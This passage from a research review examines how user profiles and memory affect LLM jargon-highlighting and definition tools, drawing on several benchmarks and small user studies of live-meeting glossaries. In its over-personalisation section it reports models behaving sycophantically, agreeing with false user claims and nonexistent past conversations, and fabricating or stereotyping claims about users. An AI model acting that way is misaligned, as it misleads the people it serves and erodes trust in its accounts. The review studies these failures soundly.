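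A record of what someone has read should reveal more about what they know than their age or job does. In *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) collected the Google search histories of 316 adults and downloaded the text of the pages they had visited, an average of 3.2 million tokens per person. Each participant also answered 36 multiple-choice general knowledge questions. For each question, a program found the five most relevant passages in the person's history and gave them to Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, which had to predict the answer.

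The model chose the same option as the participant 31% of the time, above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But the participants answered 64% of the questions correctly, so a program that always picked the correct answer would have matched them 64% of the time without knowing anything about them.

Predicting what people didn't know was also difficult. The model correctly predicted whether a participant would get a question right 54% of the time. Always predicting a right answer would have been correct 64% of the time. Predictions improved for people with more than five million tokens of history. A stronger model might make better use of the same data, but this result gives little reason to collect it.

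Some newer tools use more direct evidence about the reader instead. *ReSlide*, the presentation tool in *When Constraints Limit and Inspire* (2026), gives the model a list of terms the audience knows and a list of likely jargon, with a rule that terms on the first list are not jargon. The model doesn't have to guess about terms the audience is listed as knowing, but a person or program still has to fill in that list correctly. In *Breaking the Curse of Knowledge*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with a one-sentence profile for their meeting assistant, ParseJargon, then added feedback during the meeting and a glossary that users can keep between sessions. Nishal and colleagues, whose short descriptions preserved the difference between their two readers, suggest adding samples of a journalist's stories and the papers the journalist has saved.

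### Effort, privacy and effect

The table compares the kinds of information researchers have tested. The effects come from different tasks and models, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Information | Effort | Privacy | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subfield | One sentence | Often public | GPT-4's flagged share fell from 99.6% to 88.2%, and precision rose from 46.1% to 49.6% |
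| Publication count | A quick search | Often public | The flagged share fell to 72.7%, but recall fell to 77.5% |
| The reader's papers, in the prompt | None for a published researcher | Usually public | The flagged share fell to 95.2% |
| Age, education, gender or health reading | One sentence | Can be sensitive | GPT-4's F1 rose by 0.6 points |
| A few rated terms, in the prompt | A few minutes | Reveals gaps in knowledge | No improvement |
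| About 58 rated terms and the reader's papers, for training | About six abstracts, plus training | Reveals gaps in knowledge | F1 of 77.0 |
| Search history | An export and a lot of processing | Highly sensitive | Worse than assuming the person knew every answer |

When only the prompt can be changed, the reader's subfield is the obvious information to add first, because it takes one sentence to state and removed few of the terms that readers needed. If lists are still too long, ratings are probably the best information to collect next. A reading tool can gather them gradually by letting readers dismiss explanations they don't need. Dismissals alone would show only which terms a reader knows, so the tool should also let readers request explanations that it left out.

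Ratings can be sensitive because a list of terms that a researcher doesn't understand could embarrass them in front of an employer or a colleague. Guo and colleagues recommend storing personal data locally and letting people view or remove it at any time. *Explain Less, Understand More* adds that systems should let readers correct their profiles, and should not treat a profile as an authoritative account of what the reader knows. It also warns that a trained model can become out of date as the reader learns.

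Before collecting ratings, developers can check whether metadata has any effect by running the same abstracts with descriptions of a novice and a specialist, then comparing the share of terms flagged for each. If the model flags nearly everything for both, the description has little effect. But a shorter list for the specialist isn't enough to show that the description works, because including the publication count shortened GPT-4's lists while also removing almost a quarter of the terms that readers didn't know.

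## When user information leads a model to produce more

Details about the reader shortened GPT-4's jargon lists, but they can also lead a model to produce more. A profile adds text to the prompt, and a model may use that text even when it is irrelevant to the request. Researchers call this over-personalisation.

If a reader's profile contains the line "PhD in physics" and the text is about contract law, a model has to judge whether the profile is relevant to the reader's knowledge of legal terms and whether each term belongs on the list. It can be correct to conclude that nothing in the profile is relevant, or that no term belongs on the list. A physics doctorate is almost no evidence about whether someone knows the word "estoppel", so the list should be about the same as it would be without a profile. A model that uses the doctorate anyway might list every legal term because physicists don't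 study law, or drop several because people with doctorates are well educated.

### Choosing which preferences apply

The research closest to a selection task concerns preferences that an assistant has stored about its user. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, built a test called RPEval, in which a model reads a request and a stored preference and chooses one of three labels:

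- Ignore, if the preference shouldn't affect the reply. An example is a liking for blue when the user wants a reading list.
- Support, if the preference could improve the reply but isn't essential, such as a taste for spicy food when the user wants a restaurant.
- Dominate, if the reply has to respect the preference, as with a vegetarian who is ordering food.

The prompt included a reminder to judge whether each preference applied. The first three columns of the table show accuracy on single preferences. For requests with three to eight preferences, all irrelevant, the last column shows how often every label was correct.

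| | Ignore | Support | Dominate | All irrelevant, every label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% | 0% |

The last column in effect tests for empty answers, because the correct selection contains no preferences. Some of the low scores come from errors on individual preferences adding up within a request. People labelled 94% of the individual preferences in these cases correctly. If errors were independent, that accuracy would leave about 72% of the requests fully correct, while GPT-4.1's accuracy of 52% would leave about 5%.

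Feng and colleagues' results give mixed support to their conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5 did worst when there were several preferences, but Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, did worst when there was only one. All four models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

In one example from the study, a user asked for a gift for a cat, and irrelevant stored preferences made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more probable. This pushed the reply towards a party-like style and away from what the user wanted.

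One remedy, RP-Reasoner, has the model predict what the user would have written if they had wanted the preference used, then compare that with the actual request. Someone who wanted music with a strong rhythm would probably have asked for it, so a plain request for audio to fall asleep to suggests that the preference doesn't apply. The method also takes into account how plausible each reading is given what the assistant has stored.

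When four models wrote replies to requests with several preferences, RP-Reasoner raised the share that handled every preference correctly from 1.3% to 24.0%. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, it raised the share from 48.2% to 73.4%. A simple reminder to check whether the preferences applied did not help on the first set and lowered the share on the second to 12.6%. The reminder may have drawn attention to preferences the model would otherwise have ignored.

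### Memory in open conversation

In open conversation, a model has more room to bring in personal details than it does when choosing labels. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested six models with and without memory systems, which store facts about a user and add some of them to each prompt. The 1,700 test questions cover 20 simulated users and three forms of over-personalisation:

- Irrelevance means using personal facts that the question doesn't call for. A keen cook might ask about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two web protocols. Other questions are bait, because they seem related to the user's profile but aren't. For example, a software engineer asks how to entertain a six-year-old nephew.
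- Sycophancy means siding with the user at the expense of accuracy. An engineer at an electric-car company might ask the model to agree that electric cars never cause emissions, or a user might ask whether it remembers a conversation that never took place.
- Repetition means giving similar answers to different questions about the same interest.

GPT-4o mini, one of the six models in the test, scored irrelevance and sycophancy, so it judged its own replies as well as the others'. For repetition, a program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated

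score = 1 − average similarity between pairs of answers

The table shows some of GPT-4o mini's scores out of 100, where higher means less over-personalisation. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) searches past conversations, while Mem0 and MemU also extract and organise facts about the user.

| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Bait | Repetition | False facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
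| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| RAG | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 38.6 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 44.4 | 46.3 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 37.8 | 40.5 |

Across all the models, adding memory lowered the overall score by between 26.2% and 61.1%.

Human reviewers kept a question in the test only if the reply written with memory seemed inappropriate next to one written without it, so these drops don't show how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use. A model without memory also scores close to 100 on irrelevance almost automatically, since it has no personal facts to bring in.

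The prompts probably contributed too. They included instructions to act as the user's friend and to use the memory "when relevant". One prompt printed in the study also contains a note, apparently from the memory system, with instructions to respect all the user's preferences and briefly explain how the answer does so. The question was about budgeting strategies anyone could adopt, so a model that followed the note would have had to mention preferences unrelated to budgeting.

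### Why irrelevant memories reach the answer

Part of the problem arises before the model starts to write, because the memory systems in Hu and colleagues' test often added stored items to the prompt, up to a limit of five, even when nothing the user had said was related to the question. This resembles asking a model for the "top five" terms in an abstract, since a search for the closest matches will find some however poor they are. Requiring a minimum similarity would remove many unrelated items, but not those retrieved for bait questions, where MemU's memories had an average similarity to the question of about 80%.

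The researchers then measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes. After adjusting for length, the memory received more than twice as much attention as the user's question. They call this "memory hijacking". Attention weights alone don't show that the memory changed the answer, and the comparison of replies with and without memory is better evidence.

The January 2026 version of the study proposed a filter called Self-ReCheck. Before answering, a model reads the retrieved memories, removes whatever doesn't help with the question, and returns "NO RELEVANT CONTEXT" if nothing is left. This gives the model a no-answer option when it judges relevance. With Qwen3-8B, the filter raised OP-Bench scores by an average of 29% across five memory systems. It also improved the model's use of personal facts on a separate test by 3%, so it doesn't seem to have removed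 many useful memories.

A later version drops Self-ReCheck and compares existing filters, with uneven results. The best filter for GPT-4o mini with Mem0 used worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. It raised the score on unrelated questions from 48.2 to 88.7 and on bait from 46.2 to 70.0. But on questions about conversations that never happened, the score rose only from 22.2 to 27.0. With plain RAG, the same filter slightly lowered the score on unrelated questions, from 77.6 to 74.6.

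### Unsupported claims about the user

A model can also add to the profile itself by guessing. In Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, the test is called MirageBench and has 150 fictional users, each described by only three facts. One user is a software engineer in Seattle who recently went rock climbing and whose cat knocked over a coffee. Twelve models carried out six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday present or describing the user's home. Claude Opus 4.7 then sorted the 143,616 resulting claims about the users into four categories:

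| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates a fact | Someone who said that rock climbing was amazing enjoys it |
| Reasonable | Takes one common-sense step | Someone still watching anime at 4 am may be a night owl |
| Stereotype | Relies on what a group is supposedly like | A software engineer has a modern, functional apartment |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | A climber with a cat wants a partner who loves adventure |

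The last two categories count as going beyond the evidence. They made up from 35.1% of claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.5 at 38.5%. A human who checked 400 of the claims agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

The rate of unsupported claims varied widely by request. Across the models, it was 57.8% when the task was to describe the user's home and 27.0% when it was to choose a present, which a model can base on a stated hobby. None of the three facts needed to mention the home, so describing it required knowledge that the model didn't have. The prompt also told models to be "specific and personalized", and the judge counted a claim as unsupported even if the task required it, as when a recommendation letter has to mention some achievements. The 35% to 49% range therefore applies to demanding requests with very little evidence,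 and would probably be lower in everyday use.

The models were much more careful when asked to list reasonable inferences and give the reasoning behind each one. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of those claims incorrect. "Incorrect" may not mean quite the same as "beyond the evidence", so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that models can often distinguish an inference from a guess when asked to.

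Asking a model afterwards how much it guessed is a poor way to compare models. Qwen3-8B flagged 13.0% of its own claims as going beyond the evidence, the lowest share among the twelve models, but the judge gave it the highest. Kimi K2.5 flagged 58.2% of its own claims, while the judge flagged 43.1%. These self-checks were more useful for finding a particular model's worst replies.

### Guesses that stay in memory

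An unsupported guess can do more harm if a memory system saves it. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had twelve models keep profiles of two fictional users and update them after each of eight messages. The average number of inferred attributes in GPT-5.5's profiles grew from 18.5 to 125. For nine of the models, the number rose by a roughly constant amount with each update. GPT-5.4 nano's count barely changed because it replaced most of its entries each time.

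Growth by itself isn't a fault here, because every message gave the models new information and the prompt told them to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. Their handling of contradictions is more worrying. In the second round, GPT-5.5 had recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" for one user, and it kept that entry after the user described visiting a big city for the first time for fun. The researchers found no case of a model removing an inference because a later message contradicted it.

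A jargon tool with a memory could have the same problem. If it inferred from the physicist's doctorate that they knew little about law, and saved that as a fact, it might flag too many terms as jargon in every legal text they opened, even after they had taken a law course.

### When the right output is silence

Newer models do better at leaving personal details out of answers that don't need them. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 200 simulated users. The users' histories averaged about 400,000 tokens and drew on pooled, anonymised social media activity. Some models had more than one way of reading a history, which made eight setups in total.

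On general questions that needed no personalisation, the setups scored between 74.9% and 87.3%. Scores varied more, from 38.0% to 77.3%, when the history included a sensitive event that the answer should not mention, such as a divorce.

One of the tasks is close to a test of empty answers. The model looks through a user's recent activity unprompted and decides whether anything is worth a message. In the "idle-moment" cases nothing is, so the right output is silence. GPT-5.5 scored between 42.5% and 48.0% in its four setups, while the Gemini and Claude setups scored between 79.1% and 89.4%. GPT-5.5 presumably sent a message in more than half of these cases.

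GPT-5.5's readiness to write didn't make it better at sending useful messages. When the user needed a reminder about a close friend's unanswered message, it scored between 31.6% and 44.4%, while the other models scored between 53.4% and 55.8%.

The form of the user information also mattered, but its effect depended on the model. In one comparison, the models read either the full history or a short summary they had written themselves. The summary lowered GPT-5.5's average score for restraint from about 75% to 71%, but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from under 60% to about 70%. Jiang and colleagues then added 40 posts to the summaries. Sensitive posts lowered GPT-5.5's score by 2.5 points and Gemini's by 5.5, while ordinary posts changed the scores by less than one point. Adding material therefore doesn't always increase personalisation, and its content can matter more than its amount.

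### From conversation to jargon lists

None of these four studies tested jargon. RPEval's labelling task is the most relevant, because the model chooses from a set of items and the right choice can be none of them. However, the items are facts about the user rather than terms in a text. MirageBench's request for a list of inferences is also fairly close. The other results come from open replies and unprompted messages.

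When a model lists terms copied from a text, it can't easily over-personalise in the most obvious way, by bringing up an unrelated interest of the user's such as rock climbing. It is more likely to draw a wrong conclusion about what the reader knows. The closest evidence from research on jargon is in *Explain Less, Understand More*, where a written profile of the reader led a model to mark more terms, including more familiar ones, even though the profile contained no new facts about the reader.

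For a text on contract law, the two decisions combine as follows:

| Reader's profile | Is it relevant to the terms? | Right list |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyer | Yes | Probably empty |
| First-year law student | Yes | Terms the course hasn't covered |
| PhD in physics | Hardly | About the same as with no profile |

The physicist's case shows why a tool should keep the decisions separate. If the tool finds nothing relevant in the profile, it shouldn't return an empty list for that reason, because a physicist may need as many explanations as any other reader without legal training. Under Bayes' rule, a fact that is equally common among people who know a term and people who don't has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds that the reader knows the term.

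Developers can test for this by giving the model the same legal text several times without a profile, then with profiles that shouldn't matter, such as those of a physicist with a doctorate, a marine biologist and a violinist. The lists should differ no more between profiles than between repeated runs without one. If the physicist's list is consistently longer, the model is probably using the doctorate as evidence about the user's legal knowledge.

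A filter like Self-ReCheck could then pass on only the relevant parts of a profile, or null if there are none. Given the results for conversation, it would probably work best when the profile and the text are clearly unrelated. It might do less well on a text about laser patents, where it would have to judge relevance term by term because a physics doctorate is relevant to "population inversion" but not to "prior art".

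## What readers gain and lose when a model says less

A shorter jargon list spares readers definitions they don't need, but it can leave out some they do need. Precision and recall measure these two effects, but not how much each matters to the reader. The most direct evidence of how much they matter comes from ParseJargon and StopGap, two tools that define terms while people watch a presentation.

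### Two prompts and a one-sentence profile

ParseJargon is a browser extension for Zoom meetings. As Song, Au and colleagues explain in *ParseJargon* (2026), it works through the live captions one piece at a time, in two steps:

1. The model receives a piece of the captions and a list of the terms it has already defined. It picks out new terms that a listener might not fully understand and writes a short definition of each. The prompt includes an instruction to leave the list blank if the piece contains only common words.
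2. If the first step finds any terms, the model receives them again with a one-sentence profile of the listener's education or job, plus any terms the listener has liked or disliked. It then removes the terms this person probably knows.

A listener who works in computer vision but not earth science, for instance, would get a definition of "remote sensing" but not of "segmentation".

Both steps can end in an empty list. In the second step, the model also writes the terms it removed into a separate field, so it never has to return nothing. This might make it easier for the model to empty the glossary, though nobody has tested that. In the September 2025 version of *Breaking the Curse of Knowledge*, Song and colleagues report that two steps left fewer familiar terms than a single prompt did, but they give no figures.

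### Seven people watch each other's presentations

To test the filter, Song and colleagues recruited seven people from different teams at a technology company. Each recorded a ten-minute presentation about their own project and then watched the other six. They saw two presentations without definitions, two with definitions of every term from the first step (generic support), and two with definitions of only the terms on the filtered list (personalised support), for a total of 14 viewings of each kind. The model was GPT-4o, and the researchers corrected the transcripts by hand so that caption errors wouldn't affect the results.

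After each presentation, the viewers rated their comprehension, their engagement and the value of the work on a scale of 1 to 5. They also labelled each listed term as helpful or not, and precision here is the share they labelled helpful.

| Average per viewing | No definitions | Generic | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms shown | – | 22.57 | 9.71 |
| Helpful terms | – | 10.29 | 7.64 |
| Precision | – | 47.0% | 77.5% |
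| Comprehension | 3.07 | 3.79 | 4.29 |
| Engagement | 3.93 | 3.64 | 4.29 |
| Perceived value | 3.57 | 3.93 | 4.43 |

Generic support showed a new term about every 27 seconds, and personalised support showed about one a minute. Ratings of comprehension and value were significantly higher with personalised support than with generic support or no definitions. Generic support also improved comprehension significantly compared with no definitions, even though its list was long and included many needless entries.

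None of the differences in engagement were statistically significant. The paper states that generic support "negatively affected engagement", but the p-value for that drop was 0.74, so chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about three times in four. The interviews are better evidence that the long list bothered people. Six of the seven viewers felt overwhelmed by the number of definitions. One called them annoying, and another found them offensive because "the system treats me like I know nothing".

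The survey asked viewers how confident they felt in their understanding, so the gains in comprehension also need some caution. The September 2025 version includes a more objective check. Each viewer wrote a one-sentence takeaway and a question, and the presenters graded these without knowing who wrote them. Average relevance rose from 3.64 without definitions to 4.43 with the generic list and 4.39 with the personalised one. Depth rose from 3.25 to 3.68 and 4.04, respectively. Either list seems to have been enough to make the comments more relevant, while the filter may have helped viewers go deeper.

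Only seven people took part, and each gave two ratings per condition, so the 14 ratings per condition aren't independent and the p-values are probably too small. The display may also have made the long list seem worse than it needed to. Up to three definitions appeared at once, with no minimum time on screen, and three viewers said they sometimes had too little time to read them. Song and colleagues later kept each definition on screen for at least seven seconds.

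### How many helpful terms the filter removed

The experiment didn't measure recall. Song and colleagues asked viewers to write down any terms they still didn't understand, but the notes didn't separate terms the tool had missed from terms it had defined poorly or whose definitions had disappeared too quickly. Some viewers also found taking notes distracting.

The generic lists averaged 10.29 helpful terms and 12.28 unhelpful ones, while the personalised lists averaged 7.64 and 2.07. The filter therefore seems to have removed about ten unhelpful terms per presentation, along with between two and three helpful ones, which is about a quarter of the helpful terms in the generic lists.

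This estimate assumes that viewers would have judged the same terms the same way under both conditions. No one watched the same presentation twice, so the two averages come from different pairings of viewer and presentation. A viewer annoyed by a long list might be quicker to label its terms unhelpful. Neither count includes terms that viewers needed but the model missed in the first step.

The filter also left in some terms it should have removed. One viewer with a doctorate in applied mathematics already knew the business terms in a colleague's presentation from once launching a startup. The viewer's profile didn't mention the startup, so the filter kept those terms on the list.

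### Blank lists from short captions

Song and colleagues also ran the captions from all seven recordings through ParseJargon twice to measure its speed, which gave 1,574 pieces of caption under generic support. The model found no term to define in 1,350 of them, or 86%. By contrast, GPT-4 Turbo never returned an empty list for an abstract in the study by Nishal and colleagues.

However, the 86% overstates how often the captions contained no jargon. ParseJargon defines each term only once per meeting. If a presenter says "remote sensing" in 20 pieces of caption, the first produces a definition and the other 19 may produce nothing. A blank list in this test means there was nothing new to define, even if the caption was full of technical terms. The pieces were also short, with a median of about four seconds on screen, so many would have had no jargon anyway. The researchers measured speed and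 didn't check whether the blanks were correct.

The empty results from the second step are more informative. With the filter on, the share of pieces that produced at least one definition fell from 14.2% to 5.3%. If the first step found terms equally often with and without the filter, the filter removed every term from about five in eight of the pieces that had any. So GPT-4o could readily empty a list when it had a profile, a short list of terms and an instruction to remove the familiar ones.

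When there was something to define, the extra filtering step raised the median delay only from 1.11 to 1.60 seconds, so most definitions arrived while the caption was still on screen.

### A live meeting and a simulation

The September 2025 version also describes a trial in which ten members of one team used ParseJargon for 45 minutes in a real meeting, this time with the smaller and faster GPT-4o mini. On average, they rated it 3.9 out of 5 for improving their comprehension compared with their usual ways of dealing with jargon, and 3.6 for engagement. Two gave low ratings because the tool picked the wrong terms, and one participant already knew most of what came up.

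Song and colleagues attribute the poor selection to caption errors, the weaker model and the small amount of unfamiliar jargon in a team's own meeting. The last cause is similar to the case of the specialist who knows every term. When people need almost nothing defined, most of the definitions they see will be needless, even if the model rarely makes mistakes. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't separate the three causes.

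The simulation in the June 2026 version used ratings from the seven-person experiment to estimate how listeners' feedback and their portable glossaries would change precision over time. Because participants had rated only the terms the tool displayed, the simulation can show whether feedback removes unhelpful terms, but not whether it recovers terms the tool missed.

### The same flashcards for everyone

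Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested a similar tool, StopGap, without personalisation in *Exploring the Design Space of Real-time LLM Knowledge Support Systems*. Twenty-four employees of a consulting company who knew little about biology each watched two three-minute videos about cell biology. For one video, StopGap displayed flashcards explaining nine terms. For the other, participants could look things up themselves with tools such as Google or ChatGPT.

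Participants averaged 3.42 out of 4 on the quiz with StopGap and 3.25 without it. They rated mental demand at 13.96 out of 21 with StopGap and 14.75 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that StopGap improved understanding without noticeably adding to mental load, but the results are too weak to support the claim about understanding. The quiz was also too easy to reveal much, since more than half of the participants got full marks with StopGap, and a study of this size could easily miss a moderate increase in mental load.

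In the interviews, participants described being distracted by both kinds of error. One looked over at a flashcard for "therapeutic", realised they already knew the word, and had to turn back to the talk. Another expected a flashcard when the speaker used a technical term and, when none appeared, kept waiting for it instead of listening. A third participant found that the flashcards helped them stay focused, because they no longer got stuck on big words. That participant rated mental demand at 6 with StopGap and 19 without it.

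A definition can also fail to help someone who needs it. One participant couldn't use the definition of "microtubules" because it contained the terms "tubulin" and "eukaryotic cells".

### When a definition is worth showing

These gains and losses can be put into a simple rule. Let b be the benefit to a reader of seeing a definition they need, and c the cost of seeing one they don't. If the reader needs a definition with probability p, the average value of showing it is

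pb − (1 − p)c

Leaving the definition out has a value of zero, so a tool should show it when pb is greater than (1 − p)c, which works out to

p > c/(b + c)

If a needed definition helps a reader as much as a needless one hurts, a model should include the definition when the probability that the reader needs it is above 0.5. If a needed definition helps three times as much, the threshold falls to 0.25. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same kind of reasoning to LookOut, a scheduling assistant that had to decide when to act without a request from the user.

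The table applies the rule to a novice and an expert who are about to watch a talk on satellite images and machine learning. The probabilities are invented.

| Term | Novice needs a definition | Expert needs a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised learning | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Remote sensing | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Segmentation | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Benchmarking | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Satellite data | 0.10 | 0.01 |

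With a threshold of 0.25, the novice gets four definitions and the expert gets none. The right list is empty whenever the reader's chance of needing each term is below the threshold. For this expert, the list should stay empty unless a needed definition helps more than 11.5 times as much as a needless one hurts.

The expert's list should be empty, even though there is about a 17% chance that they need at least one of the five definitions, if the needs are independent. Showing all five would give the expert an average of 0.18 definitions that they need and 4.82 that they don't. A test that only compares lists with readers' answers would therefore count the empty list as an error about one time in six, even though it was the best decision.

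The rule depends on the probability that the reader needs a definition, which differs from the probability that they don't know the term. In the data from Guo and colleagues, readers didn't know 45.9% of the test terms but wanted definitions for only 28.6%. So they didn't want definitions for at least 38% of the unfamiliar terms. A model that correctly predicts which terms a reader doesn't know could still define too many.

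The rule also shows when ParseJargon's filter was useful. The net benefit per viewing was 10.29b − 12.28c for the generic list and 7.64b − 2.07c for the personalised list. The two are equal when b is about 3.9 times c, so the shorter, personalised list was better unless a needed definition helped these viewers almost four times as much as a needless one hindered them. They rated the personalised list higher, which suggests that the ratio was lower than that, although the ratings may also reflect things other than the definitions.

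### How scores reward long lists

F1 and F2 contain a trade-off between needed and needless definitions too, but it may not be the one readers would choose. The simplest way to see this is to score a model that marks everything. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the base rate r, which is the point where every precision-recall curve ends, as *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) explains. Its scores are therefore

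F1 = 2r/(1 + r)

F2 = 5r/(1 + 4r)

In the test by Guo and colleagues, r was 0.459, which gives an F1 of 0.63 and an F2 of 0.81. The table compares these scores with three of the better methods for the same readers, using the methods' average precision and recall.

| Method | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark every term | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Regression trained on the reader's own ratings | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Copy the ratings of the most similar colleague | 0.72 | 0.74 |
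| Llama 3.1 8B trained on the reader's own ratings | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Marking everything scores higher on F2 than all three, including the model trained separately for each reader, so a developer who chose a system by F2 on this test would choose one that makes no selection.

The advantage of marking every term depends on a high base rate. If only 10% of the terms qualified, marking them all would give an F1 of 0.18 and an F2 of 0.36, so a selective system could easily do better. Guo and colleagues' candidates were important terms from unfamiliar fields, which helps explain why so many of them qualified.

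F1 and F2 also rank ParseJargon's two lists differently. If the generic list contained every term a viewer needed, its F1 would be 0.63, compared with 0.76 for the personalised list. But its F2 would be 0.81, compared with 0.75, so the generic list would score higher on F2 even though six of the seven viewers found it overwhelming. Nishal and colleagues chose F2 because they thought that catching more jargon makes for better reading. ParseJargon's results suggest that this isn't true for people following a talk, though it may be for a journalist working through an abstract.

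A model maximizes F1 by marking the items whose probability of being correct is above half its best possible F1, as calculated earlier for pooled scores. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this for any model whose probabilities are accurate. A weaker model has a lower best F1 and thus a lower threshold, so it should mark items that a better model would leave out.

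Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 0.5. Under the display rule, this means F1 always gives the benefit of a needed definition at least as much weight as the harm of a needless one. It therefore can't represent an expert who would rather miss an occasional definition than see one they don't need.

In the extreme case, a model has no information that separates one item from another, so it gives them all the same probability. Lipton and colleagues showed that such a model maximises its expected F1 by marking every item, however few qualify. GPT-4 did nearly the same when it had no information about the reader, although there is no evidence that it did so to raise its F1. Under the display rule, the same model should show everything if the base rate is above c/(b + c) and nothing if it is below. When b equals c, that threshold is 0.5, so at a base rate of 0.459 the model should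 show nothing.

Another problem with using F1 to decide what one reader sees is that the decision about each item depends on the rest of the batch. Lipton and colleagues describe an item with a 10% chance of qualifying. The best rule for F1 marks it if every other item in the batch is less likely to qualify. If the batch has many other items, each with a 50% chance, the threshold rises to about one third and the rule leaves it out. Whether a reader sees a definition of "remote sensing" would then depend on which other terms, and perhaps which other readers, were in the same test.

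### A score based on benefit and cost

One alternative is to score each list as b times the number of needed terms minus c times the number of needless ones. In the earlier example, a student needs three of the six terms a model lists and a specialist needs none. The table gives each reader's score, first in terms of b and c and then with b = 2 and c = 1.

| System | Total value | With b = 2, c = 1 |
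|---|---|---|
| Six terms to both readers | 3b − 9c | −3 |
| Six to the student, none to the specialist | 3b − 3c | 3 |
| None to either reader | 0 | 0 |

This avoids two of the problems with scoring empty sets. A correct empty answer scores zero, which is a defined score and higher than the score for a list of needless terms. A system that always returns nothing also scores zero, so it ranks below any system whose lists do more good than harm.

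The drawback is that someone has to choose b and c, and no study has measured them for jargon. A researcher could report results for several ratios, or ask readers how many needless definitions they would accept to get one they needed. Choosing F2 also sets a ratio, of at least four to one, without consulting readers.

### Readers who stop looking

One argument for long lists is that a needless definition takes only a moment to skip, but without a definition, someone who misunderstands a term at the start of a talk may not be able to follow the rest. Readers can also skip a highlighted word in an abstract much more easily than listeners can ignore a pop-up during a talk, so ParseJargon and StopGap may overstate the harm of needless definitions in written text. One StopGap participant liked being able to choose what to take from the flashcards.

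Novices seem to have the most to gain from long lists because they need more of the definitions, but a long list isn't necessarily best even for them. Another StopGap participant thought a steady stream of new information would overwhelm someone with no background knowledge. Song and colleagues noticed that the filter helped most when the viewer's background was far from the speaker's, but with only seven viewers this is weak evidence. In any case, a good filter should keep most of a novice's list.

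Needless definitions may also do more harm as they accumulate. Hospital staff who see too many irrelevant warnings can start to dismiss all of them, including the important ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. The same could happen with software that checks other people's work, such as the calculation checker in the earlier clinic example, where about four in five alarms were false.

If readers react to jargon lists in this way, a long list could help them less than a short one even though it has more helpful terms. ParseJargon's generic list had 10.29 helpful terms and its personalised list had 7.64. Suppose viewers read every definition on the short list, but can't tell in advance which definitions on the long list they need. If they read less than 74% of the long list (7.64/10.29), they would read fewer helpful definitions than with the short list.

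The existing studies were too short to test how extra definitions affect people who use a tool every day for months. Each ParseJargon viewer saw the generic list for about 20 minutes in total, and StopGap's flashcards were on screen for about three minutes. Over months, people might gradually lose trust in the tool, or they might get used to ignoring the extra definitions with little effort.

Needless definitions can also be condescending, as the viewer who found them offensive pointed out. Readers with more expertise need fewer definitions and are probably more bothered by needless ones, so their lists should be shorter.

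### Definitions that wait for a click

Besides showing a definition or leaving it out, a tool can underline a term and show the definition only when the reader clicks. An underline helps less than a full definition, since some readers won't notice it or bother to click, but it also does much less harm when the reader already knows the term.

Suppose a full definition has a benefit of 3 when the reader needs it and a cost of 1 when they don't, while an underline has a benefit of 2 and a cost of 0.1. The underline is better than nothing when

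p > 0.1/(2 + 0.1), or about 0.05

and the full definition is better than the underline when

p > (1 − 0.1)/((3 − 2) + (1 − 0.1)), or about 0.47

The novice in the earlier table would then get three full definitions and two underlined terms, instead of four definitions. The expert would get no definitions and one underlined term, "self-supervised learning". Horvitz's scheduling assistant had a similar middle option, which was to ask the user before acting.

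Several StopGap participants wanted this kind of control. One suggested hovering over a word in the subtitles and clicking to add its flashcard to a stack. Others wanted to turn the flashcards off when there were too many, or go back to earlier ones. Liu and colleagues sort the possible designs by whether the user decides, the system decides, or the system suggests and the user decides.

Some products already combine these approaches. JargonLens, a YouTube extension, shows definitions automatically but lets viewers mark terms as known so that they stop appearing, according to its Chrome Web Store page. Viewers can also double-click a definition for a longer explanation. PaperGloss automatically detects unfamiliar jargon in papers and also lets readers select any term to get an explanation fitted to their level, according to its Chrome Web Store page. Both descriptions are the makers' own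 and include no measurements of how well the features work.

Definitions on request work only if readers realize which terms they don't understand. One StopGap participant had confused "pathogenesis" with "photosynthesis" and noticed only because a flashcard appeared. If the tool had shown definitions only after a click, that person might never have found out. Another participant couldn't look up terms they had heard because they didn't know how to spell them. Clickable subtitles would solve that problem.

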